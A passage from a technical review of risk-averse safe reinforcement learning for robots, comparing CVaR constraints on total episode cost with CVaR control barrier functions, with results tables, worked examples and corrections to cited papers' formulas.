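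In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past one fixed hazard and incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside the hazard. The cost limit was 15 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues trained each method for 3 million steps with each of three seeds, then ran its final policies for 300 episodes.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at β = 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
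| Constrained Policy Optimization | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst-Case SAC, β = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst-Case SAC, β = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-Case SAC, β = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but its tail cost was two and a half times that of unconstrained SAC. Nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Only Worst-Case SAC trained at β = 0.1 brought the tail cost within the limit, and it had the lowest return of the six agents. It took longer routes to stay well away from the hazard.

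### When costs are not Gaussian

In the example with 90 free episodes and 10 that cost 50, the standard deviation is 15. Even with the exact mean and variance, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 31 at β = 0.1, where the true value is 50. At β = 0.5 it gives about 17, where the true value is 10. The formula can therefore be too optimistic in the far tail and too pessimistic elsewhere. (Replacing k with √((1 − β)/β), which is 3 at β = 0.1, would cover every distribution with the same mean and variance. This example is the worst case, since 5 + 3 × 15 = 50.)

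In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) replace the two networks with one that takes a level q between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the q-quantile of the cost. They train it by quantile regression, which weights errors by q when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − q when it is below. To estimate CVaR, they average the network's outputs at random levels between 1 − β and 1.

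They compared the two critics on a toy game in which a spy goes on up to 100 missions, choosing how much risk to take on each. Riskier missions yield more information but leave more traces, which count as the cost. In one version, every spy completes all 100 missions, so the total cost is roughly normal. In the other, spies who have learned too little after five missions must retire, which splits the costs into a low group and a high group. At β = 0.1, both critics kept the CVaR within budget in the first version, but the Gaussian critic failed to do so in the second. In that version, the Gaussian critic was safe only for β between 0.7 and 1, and became less safe as β fell. The quantile critic met the budget at every β they tried, but was more conservative than necessary at small β.

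### Errors from data gathered by older policies

Averaging a safety critic's values over states in the replay buffer can give the wrong expected cost per episode for the current policy, even if the critic is exact at every state and action. Suppose a robot chooses between a harmless corridor and one where it always incurs a cost of 50. The policies that filled the buffer took the costly corridor 10% of the time, and the current policy takes it 60% of the time. The average over stored corridor states is 5, which is within a budget of 25, but the current policy's average is 30.

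Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplier averages over replayed states, while the constraint applies to episodes from their start. They argue that the substitution is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, that the replay buffer gets closer to the current policy over time, and that the method works well in practice even when these conditions don't hold.

Averaging over states causes another error that fresh data would not remove. Suppose an episode's cost depends only on its starting layout, and one layout in ten costs 50 while the others cost nothing. An exact critic gives a CVaR of 50 for the bad layouts and 0 for the rest, which averages 5. With a budget of 25, the multiplier falls to zero, even though the CVaR over all episodes is 50 at β = 0.1. The average of the separate CVaRs cannot exceed the CVaR over all episodes, so this error can only make the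 policy look safer than it is.

Discounting adds a further mismatch. If cost arrives evenly over 1,000 steps, a total of 15 corresponds to a discounted total of about 1.5 at γ = 0.99. But 15 unsafe steps at the start of an episode have a discounted total of about 14, while 15 at the end add almost nothing to it.

Kim and Oh (2022) address the first of these errors, the shift from old policies to the new one, by limiting how far each update can move the policy. Their earlier on-policy method constrained CVaR within a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy where approximations of the return and the CVaR are accurate. Each update picks the best policy in this neighbourhood whose approximate CVaR meets the budget. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* extends the method to replay data. It derives new approximations for states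 that older policies visited, bounds their error in terms of the distances between policies, and adapts the size of the trust region to keep this error small. Data from very different policies therefore restricts each update more, which reduces the benefit of reusing data.

They also use the Gaussian formula, so the bound does not remove the error from the formula's assumption about the tail. They tested the method in the MuJoCo and Safety Gym simulators and on a Jackal, a real wheeled robot. They report that, in earlier work, both their on-policy method and Worst-Case SAC had fewer violations than learners that constrain the expected cost.

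### Where results stand in 2026

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) argues against Worst-Case SAC's multiplier because it depends on the critic it is supposed to correct. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. Their algorithm keeps a quantile critic in the actor's loss but updates the multiplier from the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs. This also keeps errors from averaging over states and from discounting out of the multiplier update. The recent episodes still come from slightly older actors.

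They prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is wrong by at most δ/√β. An error of 1 can therefore shift the CVaR by up to about 3.2 at β = 0.1 and up to 10 at β = 0.01. Another theorem bounds the probability of going over budget, but it has a factor of 1 − β that should be β. With an exponential tail and β = 0.9, it gives less than 4% when the correct figure is about 33%.

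On ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, their algorithm had the lowest mean cost on seven, counting one tie. On Walker2d, where a simulated robot must walk within a speed limit, its mean cost was 5.1, compared with 29.1 for the quantile version of Worst-Case SAC and a budget of 25. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, Worst-Case SAC had a lower mean cost (3.2 compared with 16.9) but half the return. These figures are all means, so they don't show whether either method controlled the tail of the cost distribution.

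Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution by running each final policy for 100 episodes without random exploration. They called a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at β = 0.1 was within the cost budget of 25. Five standard algorithms that constrain the expected cost had CVaRs of 110 to 455 on three navigation tasks, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal1, Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but a CVaR of 139.

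Stronger constraints did not help on these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried a critic that predicts whether safety is still possible, a state variable for the remaining budget, a multiplier driven by the CVaR of recent episodes, and a quantile critic. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130.

They had more success with robots that must run within a speed limit. Their algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration, an approach adapted from the ORAC algorithm (McCarthy et al., 2025). The table gives the return and then the CVaR at β = 0.1, averaged over training seeds.

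| Task | OQ-SAC | Worst-Case SAC, Gaussian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 2,756 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | −683 / 4.5 | 2,909 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 481 / 34.3 | 1,273 / 6.8 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,016 / 179.8 | 1,164 / 97 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 / 358 | not tested | −0.2 / 475 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 / 204 | not tested | 0.0 / 76 |

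The results for Worst-Case SAC come from a reimplementation with the multiplier fixed at 5, so they don't test the original algorithm's adaptive multiplier. In Keswani and colleagues' experiments, the quantile version scored 2,846 on Ant. Tetteh and Fleming also set OQ-SAC's multiplier by hand for each task.

The tail penalty may not be what made OQ-SAC safe. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on the mean cost, the policies for HalfCheetah and Hopper were still tail-safe with every seed. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both tasks when they trained it with a mean budget of 10 or 5, but they used only one seed. In principle, a low enough mean budget always works, because costs can't be negative and the CVaR is therefore at most the mean divided by β. At β = 0.1, a mean of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25.

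They suggest that a learner can control the tail when it can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Nearly all the OQ-SAC episodes they checked on HalfCheetah and Walker2d were both, compared with only 7% on the PointButton1 navigation task. But at least one method controlled the tail on each running or walking task, and none did on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could explain the pattern. In a one-seed experiment on PointGoal1, the CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 397 with sixteen. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the CVaR was 116 because the remaining episodes had such high costs.

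### From total cost to state safety

A policy that counts as tail-safe in these tests can still be unsafe in every episode. With a budget of 25, a robot that breaks its speed limit for exactly 25 steps in each episode has a CVaR of 25 and passes. The budget has to be below one violation for the constraint to limit the probability of leaving a safe set.

Let N be the number of steps in an episode at which the state is outside the safe set, and let d be less than 1. Then

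CVaR_β(N) ≤ d if and only if E[N] ≤ βd

Suppose that CVaR_β(N) ≤ d. If a fraction β or more of episodes contained a violation, every episode in the worst fraction β would have N ≥ 1, and the CVaR would be at least 1, which contradicts the limit. Fewer than a fraction β of episodes therefore contain violations. These all belong to the worst fraction β, and the other episodes in that fraction have N = 0. The CVaR is therefore E[N]/β, which gives E[N] ≤ βd. The converse holds because the CVaR of a non-negative quantity is never more than its mean divided by β.

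An episode with a violation has N ≥ 1, so the probability of a violation is at most E[N]. The constraint therefore implies

P(the system leaves the safe set during an episode) ≤ βd

With β = 0.1 and d = 0.5, at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. The result fails at d = 1 because a policy with exactly one violation in every episode has a CVaR of 1 and so satisfies the constraint.

For violation counts, a CVaR constraint with a budget below 1 is an expected-cost constraint with a smaller budget. An ordinary critic for the mean is enough, provided it does not discount the count, and it avoids the Gaussian formula's error. When each unsafe episode has a single violation, the Gaussian formula would allow a violation rate of about 6.5% in this example, above the true limit of 5%, even with the exact mean and variance.

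Budgets this small are hard to meet. In a driving simulation, Keswani and colleagues set a budget of 0.1 per episode, with a cost of 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Every method's average cost stayed above the budget. The CVaR is never below the mean, so none of these policies would satisfy the CVaR constraint at any β.

When violations are rare, the learner also has little data about them. If one episode in a thousand contains a violation, about 90% of windows of 100 recent episodes contain none. A multiplier based on such a window keeps falling until the next violation.

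### What the constraint can protect

This approach requires much less from the designer than a safety filter. The environment only has to provide a cost for each transition. There is no need to find a function h that satisfies the barrier condition, predict the next state, or solve an optimisation problem while the system runs. This helps with robots whose motion is hard to model. Kushwaha and Biron's Koopman filter could not keep HalfCheetah within its speed limit, while OQ-SAC's final policies had no violations on HalfCheetah in evaluation. These results come from separate experiments, so they are not directly comparable.

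However, as with a limit on expected cost, the learner has to incur costs to learn what they are. OQ-SAC begins with 10,000 random steps, then shifts its exploration towards actions whose cost may be lower than the critics' average estimate. A filter with a valid barrier and model would protect the system from the first step onward.

A limit on total cost also doesn't bound the risk at a particular state. With β = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a policy can satisfy the constraint even if it enters a certain junction in 4% of episodes and crashes there every time, provided that it is safe everywhere else.

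## Applying a risk measure to the barrier condition

A risk measure can also apply to one step at a time, which limits the danger in every state the system visits, including that junction. When noise affects the motion, the next value of h is random, and there may be no action that satisfies the barrier condition for every possible noise value. A filter can instead require

CVaR_β(h(x′)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x)

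Here CVaR averages the lowest fraction β of the possible values of h(x′), rather than the highest values as it does for a cost, because a low h is dangerous. *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames, 2020) calls a function h that satisfies this condition a CVaR barrier function.

Papers use opposite conventions for the risk level. Ahmadi and colleagues call β a confidence level, as Ying and colleagues do, but a smaller value is more cautious in the Ahmadi paper and less cautious in the Ying paper. Ahmadi and colleagues also write α for 1 − η, so their α = 0.8 corresponds to η = 0.2.

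### Four bounds for the same noise

Suppose the point approaching the wall moves by x′ = x + 0.1u + w, where w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The average of h(x′) is 1 − x − 0.1u, and its CVaR is lower by 0.01k. The factor k is the one in Worst-Case SAC's Gaussian formula, about 1.75 at β = 0.1. With η = 0.2, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(1 − x) − 0.1k

Three other requirements give the same inequality with a different k. The first applies the barrier condition to the average of h(x′). The second, a chance constraint, requires the barrier condition to hold with probability at least 1 − β. The third, worst-case CVaR, takes the lowest CVaR among all noise distributions with the given mean and variance. The table compares them at β = 0.1. The failure rates assume that the noise is Gaussian and that the filter executes the largest allowed action.

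| Requirement | k | Largest action at x = 0.8 | How often the barrier condition fails | Distance from the wall at which the largest action is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 0.40 | 50% | 0 |
| Chance constraint | 1.28 | 0.27 | 10% | 0.064 |
| CVaR | 1.75 | 0.22 | 4% | 0.088 |
| Worst-case CVaR | 3 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.15 |

A failure of the barrier condition is more serious at the wall than away from it. At x = 0.8, a failure means only that the point used up more than a fifth of its margin. Under the CVaR bound, the average next h is about 0.178, so the noise would have to be almost 18 standard deviations to carry the point past the wall. At x = 1, the right-hand side of the barrier condition is zero, so a failure puts the point outside the safe set, which happens 4% of the time.

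With Gaussian noise, CVaR at β = 0.1 gives the same filter as a chance constraint at β ≈ 0.04. The two differ by more than the choice of β when rare disturbances are large. Suppose the noise is usually zero, but on 5% of steps a gust pushes the point 0.1 towards the wall. A chance constraint at β = 0.1 is unaffected by the gust and allows an action of 0.4 at x = 0.8. If the policy keeps pushing forward, the point gets within 0.1 of the wall and the next gust carries it past. Under CVaR, the gust makes up half of the worst tenth of outcomes, so the average position over that tenth is 0.05 closer to the wall. The action u can then be at most −0.1, so the point has to move away from the wall. A gust of 0.2 would double this 0.05 margin but leave the chance constraint unchanged.

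### The induction proof

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that their condition carries over from one step to the next. The proof uses two properties of CVaR. CVaR is monotone, so raising every outcome can't lower it, and multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies the CVaR by the same constant.

At the first step, the condition gives

CVaR_β(h(x₁)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x₀)

At the second step, it gives CVaR_β(h(x₂)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x₁), where the CVaR is over the noise in that step and x₁ is known. Before the system moves, x₁ is random, so both sides of this inequality are random. Taking the CVaR of both sides over x₁ gives

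CVaR_β(CVaR_β(h(x₂))) ≥ (1 − η)CVaR_β(h(x₁)) ≥ (1 − η)²h(x₀)

Repeating this t times shows that the t-fold nested CVaR of h(xₜ) is at least (1 − η)ᵗh(x₀), which is non-negative if the system starts in the safe set. Ahmadi and colleagues call such a system CVaR-safe.

The proof requires the condition to hold in unsafe states too, because x₁ may already lie outside the safe set. The induction fails if the filter has no solution outside the safe set, even if it always has one inside.

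### Nested risk and episode risk

Nested CVaR differs from the CVaR of h(xₜ) over all runs. Suppose h starts at 2 and falls by 1 with probability 0.1 at each of two steps. At β = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes at each step is a fall, so the nested CVaR is 0, even though h falls twice in only 1% of runs. The worst tenth of all runs consists of this 1% with h = 0 and another 9% with h = 1, so the ordinary CVaR is 0.9.

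Nesting is more cautious in that example, but it can also be less cautious. Suppose a system with h = 0 moves to state A or state B with equal probability, and h is 0 in both. From B, the next h is always 0. From A, it is −0.5 with probability 5% and 0.5 otherwise, so its CVaR at β = 0.1 is 0. The condition therefore holds at every step, and the nested CVaR is 0. But over all runs, h ends at −0.5 in 2.5% of cases and at 0 in 50%, so the ordinary CVaR of h at that time is −0.125, even though the system is CVaR-safe in the nested sense.

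Nesting lets a filter enforce the risk condition using only the current state. It also makes the risk measure time-consistent, which means that if one plan is at least as safe as another from every state they might reach later, it can't count as less safe now. The CVaR of an episode's total cost is not time-consistent. Whether an episode belongs to the worst tenth depends on all the other episodes, and how much risk the system should take now can depend on the cost it has already incurred.

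The two constraints also measure different quantities. Nested CVaR concerns the value of h at a single time, so a run that leaves the safe set counts as safe again once it returns. A constraint on total cost counts every unsafe step in the episode.

### Computing the filter

Like an ordinary safety filter, Ahmadi and colleagues' filter executes the action closest to the nominal one among those that satisfy its condition. They assume that the noise takes finitely many values with known probabilities. Their printed formula for CVaR averages the upper tail, which is right for a cost but wrong for h, where the upper tail contains the safest outcomes. In the wall example, this formula would give a bound of about 0.58 at x = 0.8 instead of 0.22.

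Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, give the formula for the lower tail. It is equivalent to

CVaR_β(h) = max over s of { s − E[max(s − h, 0)]/β }

The correction also makes the filter easier to compute. If h is affine and the next state is affine in the action, the filter can treat s as an additional variable, with one more variable eᵢ for each noise value. If noise value i has probability pᵢ and leads to the next state xᵢ′, the constraints are

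s − (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …)/β ≥ (1 − η)h(x), with eᵢ ≥ s − h(xᵢ′) and eᵢ ≥ 0

These constraints are all linear, so the filter is a quadratic program (QP). Ahmadi and colleagues used a more complicated solver for differences of convex functions because the upper-tail formula makes the set of allowed actions non-convex.

The method is illustrated with a walking robot that has to avoid obstacles, using a linear model that predicts its motion from one footstep to the next. In this example, the robot violated the constraint when the barrier condition applied only to the average, and stayed safe under the CVaR condition.

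### Other risk measures

The induction doesn't depend on the exact formula for CVaR. Singletary and colleagues extend it to any coherent risk measure and call the resulting function a risk control barrier function. Coherent risk measures are defined by four properties, including monotonicity and scaling, and include expected value and CVaR.

A second version of their condition brings a system back after a violation:

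CVaR_β(h(x′)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) + ηε

The added term is a margin that draws the system towards h = ε instead of h = 0. If h₀ is the negative starting value, the nested risk becomes non-negative after at most

log((ε − h₀)/ε)/log(1/(1 − η))

steps. With h₀ = −0.05, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.2, this is 3.1, so the fourth step is enough. (For their own test, Singletary and colleagues give the bound as 0.37 seconds, although the formula counts steps.)

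The filter was tested on a simulated cart-pole whose cart had to stay on one side of a line. When the barrier condition applied to the average, noise often carried the cart across the line. With CVaR at β = 0.01, the cart stayed on the safe side throughout. Each solve took about 0.7 milliseconds, even though the optimization problem was nonlinear. The published comparison shows only one trajectory per filter, so it illustrates the method but does not measure a failure rate.

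### When only the mean and variance are known

Computing CVaR requires the noise distribution, whose tail is the hardest part to estimate. *A Risk-Aware Control* (Kishida, 2023) uses worst-case CVaR instead. If the safe set lies on one side of a flat boundary, the margin is σ times √((1 − β)/β), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in h. The same square-root factor would make Worst-Case SAC's formula cover every distribution. The margin doesn't depend on the action or the state, so it can be calculated in advance and the filter remains a QP. The filter is also a QP when the safe set has several flat sides. For an ellipsoid, Kishida derives a sufficient condition that leads to a semidefinite program, which takes more computation but is still convex.

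For a flat boundary, the condition is equivalent to a chance constraint that holds for every distribution with this mean and variance. A designer who allows for all these distributions therefore gets the same filter with CVaR as with a chance constraint.

Kishida writes that the condition differs from the 2022 definition. The two differ if CVaR averages the upper tail of h, as in Ahmadi and colleagues' printed formula. With the lower-tail formula that Singletary and colleagues give, they are the same for a single known distribution. Worst-case CVaR is also coherent, so the induction proof applies to it.

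Kishida's test used an inverted pendulum with η = 0.2 and a risk level of 0.3. For the flat boundary, these settings give a margin of about 0.005 in units of h. Without noise, h follows h(x′) = 0.8h(x) + 0.005 while the constraint is active, and settles at 0.025. The pendulum's distance from the boundary is therefore at least five times the margin, not equal to it as Kishida states.

This helps explain why the pendulum stayed safe at a seemingly lax risk level. Noise makes h vary around 0.025 with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the boundary is more than four standard deviations away. An ordinary filter that ignored the noise kept the pendulum close to the boundary, and the pendulum often crossed it.

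### How per-step risk adds up

In a safe state, the CVaR condition guarantees that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Over K steps, this gives

P(the system is safe throughout) ≥ (1 − β)^K

At β = 0.1, the bound is 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. A tighter bound requires more information about the system, but the true probability can be much higher.

How well the filter prevents crossings depends largely on η. Suppose a policy keeps pushing the point towards the wall through the CVaR filter with η = 0.2. The margin then follows h(x′) = 0.8h(x) + 0.0175 plus noise. It settles around 0.088 with a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the wall is more than five standard deviations away. The chance that the point crosses the wall within 1,000 steps is below 0.01%. No other policy can do worse behind this filter, since it can only leave a larger margin.

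At η = 1, the filter lets the point use its entire margin at once. The average next h is only 0.0175, so the point crosses the wall on 4% of steps, and the chance of staying safe for 50 steps is about 13%. The two filters have the same β and satisfy the same theorem. A small η protects the system from a run of moderately bad noise by keeping it away from the boundary.

A designer who wants a guarantee from the bound alone has to choose a very small β, about 0.00002 for a total risk of 2% over 1,000 steps. With Gaussian noise, k then rises to about 4.3, and the bound at x = 0.8 becomes −0.03. Worst-case CVaR gives k ≈ 224 and a bound of about −22, which is useless in practice. Knowing only the variance makes the condition slightly more conservative at β = 0.1, but far too conservative for rare events.

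Stored data don't easily fill this gap, because 2,000 one-step errors are far too few to estimate the tail at so small a β. The tail therefore comes entirely from an assumed distribution. Kushwaha and Biron's margin for a whole episode has the same problem.

### A policy that chooses its own risk level

A fixed β can make a robot too cautious in a crowd, or leave the filter with no solution. One can start with a small β and raise it until the QP has a solution, but this weakens the guarantee when the situation is most difficult. *Reinforcement Learning for Risk Adaptation via Differentiable CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a policy to choose the risk level. The method, DiffCVaR, steers a simulated robot through moving obstacles.

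At each step, the policy outputs a nominal action and, for each observed obstacle i, a risk level βᵢ and an extra distance ΔRᵢ to keep from it. The barrier is the squared distance to the obstacle minus the square of the required distance, which includes ΔRᵢ. A differentiable filter then computes the executed action.

The obstacle's motion follows a Gaussian mixture, meaning that it chooses at random between several modes, each with its own Gaussian noise. In the tests, an obstacle continued forward with probability 0.6 or swerved to either side with probability 0.2 each. Let H be dh/dt + αh, with α a positive constant, so that the continuous-time barrier condition is H ≥ 0. In mode m, H is Gaussian with mean μₘ and standard deviation σₘ, and the filter requires

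μₘ − kσₘ ≥ 0 for every mode m

The mean is linear in the action and σₘ doesn't depend on the action, so the filter is a QP with one constraint for each mode of each obstacle. If the action satisfies the constraints for all of obstacle i's modes, the barrier condition for that obstacle holds with probability at least 1 − βᵢ.

This guarantee covers the probability, not the CVaR of the whole mixture. The mixture's CVaR can be negative even when each mode has a CVaR of 0, as happened with states A and B in the earlier example, whose mixture had a CVaR of −0.125. A chance constraint on each mode would guarantee the same probability with a smaller k. The method also applies the same risk level to every mode, so an unlikely swerve restricts the robot as much as a likely one.

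### The guarantee over a whole run

If β is the sum of the risk levels for all obstacles, Wang and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − β)^K. The proof assumes that:

- the robot starts in a safe state;
- the mixture describes the obstacles' motion correctly;
- the QP has a solution at every step;
- the barrier condition continues to hold between measurements with the stated probability.

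The last assumption requires short sampling intervals and a further margin at each measurement. In the tests, the simulator gave the filter the true mixture parameters, so the results don't show what happens when a robot has to estimate them. The deployed filter also allows slack, and the proof doesn't cover steps that use it.

The policy could choose a total β of up to 0.5. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so at this maximum the guaranteed probability falls below 1% within 0.7 seconds. To guarantee 90% over an eight-second run, β would have to stay below about 0.0013. The bound therefore gives no useful assurance for the tested range of risk levels, though the filter may still reduce collisions.

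### Results by number of obstacles

Wang and colleagues trained DiffCVaR with 20 obstacles and tested it over ten seeds with 50 episodes each. Success rates differ greatly between versions of the paper, and the table comes from one of them. An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches its goal without a collision. The first two columns are for a robot that can move in any direction, and the third is for one that has to turn to change direction.

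| Method | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles | 20 obstacles, turning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR filter with a fixed risk level | 67.6% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without a filter | 62.8% | 33.8% | 55.8% |
| The same, with a filter added after training | 67.8% | 39.8% | 57.0% |
| BarrierNet, a differentiable filter that ignores noise | 68.2% | not reported | 64.4% |
| DiffCVaR | 72.4% | 44.2% | 66.2% |

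In another version, DiffCVaR's success rate is 97.0% with 20 obstacles and 88.2% with 30. The ranking of the methods within one version is therefore better evidence than the absolute rates.

In the version shown in the table, the policy observed only the nearest visible obstacle. The filter constrains only observed obstacles, so its guarantee didn't cover the other 19 or 29. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the non-learning filters' failures to QPs that had no solution. For the turning robot, an ordinary CBF filter, which ignores the noise, succeeded in 61.4% of episodes, compared with 58.6% for the fixed CVaR filter.

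Training with the filter in place did better than adding it afterwards, but DiffCVaR's lead over the best alternative was small. In the first setting, a learner that predicts how crowds move reached 71.6% with a filter, and on the turning robot, BarrierNet was within two points of DiffCVaR. The table also doesn't separate the effect of the learned risk level from that of the learned distance.

### An off-policy version

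Nothing in the paper indicates that DiffCVaR learns off-policy. Wang and colleagues describe an actor-critic method but don't name a training algorithm or mention a replay buffer. The method's critic estimates the return from a state, V(x), which is typical of on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

An off-policy version could combine the filter with SAC and a critic trained on executed actions. Each transition in the buffer would need:

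- the state, including the observed obstacles, and the predicted mixture for each one;
- the nominal action, risk levels and extra distances that the actor chose;
- the executed action and any slack;
- the reward, the next state and the mixture predicted there.

The executed action and the next state remain valid, but the learner has to recompute much of the rest during training. The critic's target and the actor's loss work as in Emam and colleagues' design, except that each new sample from the actor also includes risk levels and distances, which the learner has to use when solving the QP. If the obstacle prediction model has changed, the learner also has to recompute the mixtures from the stored observations. The old risk levels are useful for checking what guarantee applied when the robot collected the data, but they provide no information about the current policy.

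Letting the actor choose the risk level β also gives it a gradient when the filter is limiting its action. In the wall example, a nominal action above the limit receives no gradient through the filter, but raising β from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the executed action by about 0.005, so the actor does receive a gradient for β. If the best action at x = 0.8 is 0.2, the actor can keep proposing 1.0 and learn to set β to about 0.058, which makes the filter execute 0.2. A learned β may therefore be just another way to control the executed action, so a low value in some state doesn't show that the policy has learned to associate that state with danger.

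SAC's entropy bonus would reward the actor for varying β as well as the action, so the robot would sometimes explore with a high risk level. The guarantee that holds throughout training is therefore the one for the highest β the designer allows.

### Comparing and combining the three constraints

The ordinary barrier condition, the CVaR of total cost and the CVaR barrier require different information from the designer and fail in different ways.

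| | Barrier condition | CVaR of total cost | CVaR barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | The next value of h | The average total cost of the worst fraction β of episodes | The average of the lowest fraction β of next values of h |
| When it applies | At every step, including during training | To the final policy, if training succeeds | At every step, including during training |
| What the designer must know | h, a model and a bound on its error | A cost for each transition | h, a model and the noise distribution, or its mean and variance |
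| How it fails | The error exceeds its bound, or no allowed action meets the condition | The critic misjudges the tail, or the data contain too few violations | Per-step risks add up, the noise distribution is wrong, or no allowed action meets the condition |

If the noise has a known limit and the actuators can handle the margin this requires, the ordinary condition with that margin is better, because its guarantee doesn't weaken with time. A CVaR barrier is useful when the noise has no known limit, or when allowing for the worst possible disturbance would leave the system no room to move.

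A designer can also combine a CVaR barrier with a constraint on total cost. The filter limits the risk of each action from the first step of training. A safety critic, trained off-policy on the executed actions, estimates how often the filtered system still leaves the safe set during an episode. If the estimate is too high, the actor's loss can discourage it from staying near the boundary, or the designer can lower the highest allowed β. Because the filter makes violations rare, the critic will have few of them to learn from. A cost that starts to rise at a small positive h would give the critic more data but make the policy somewhat more cautious.
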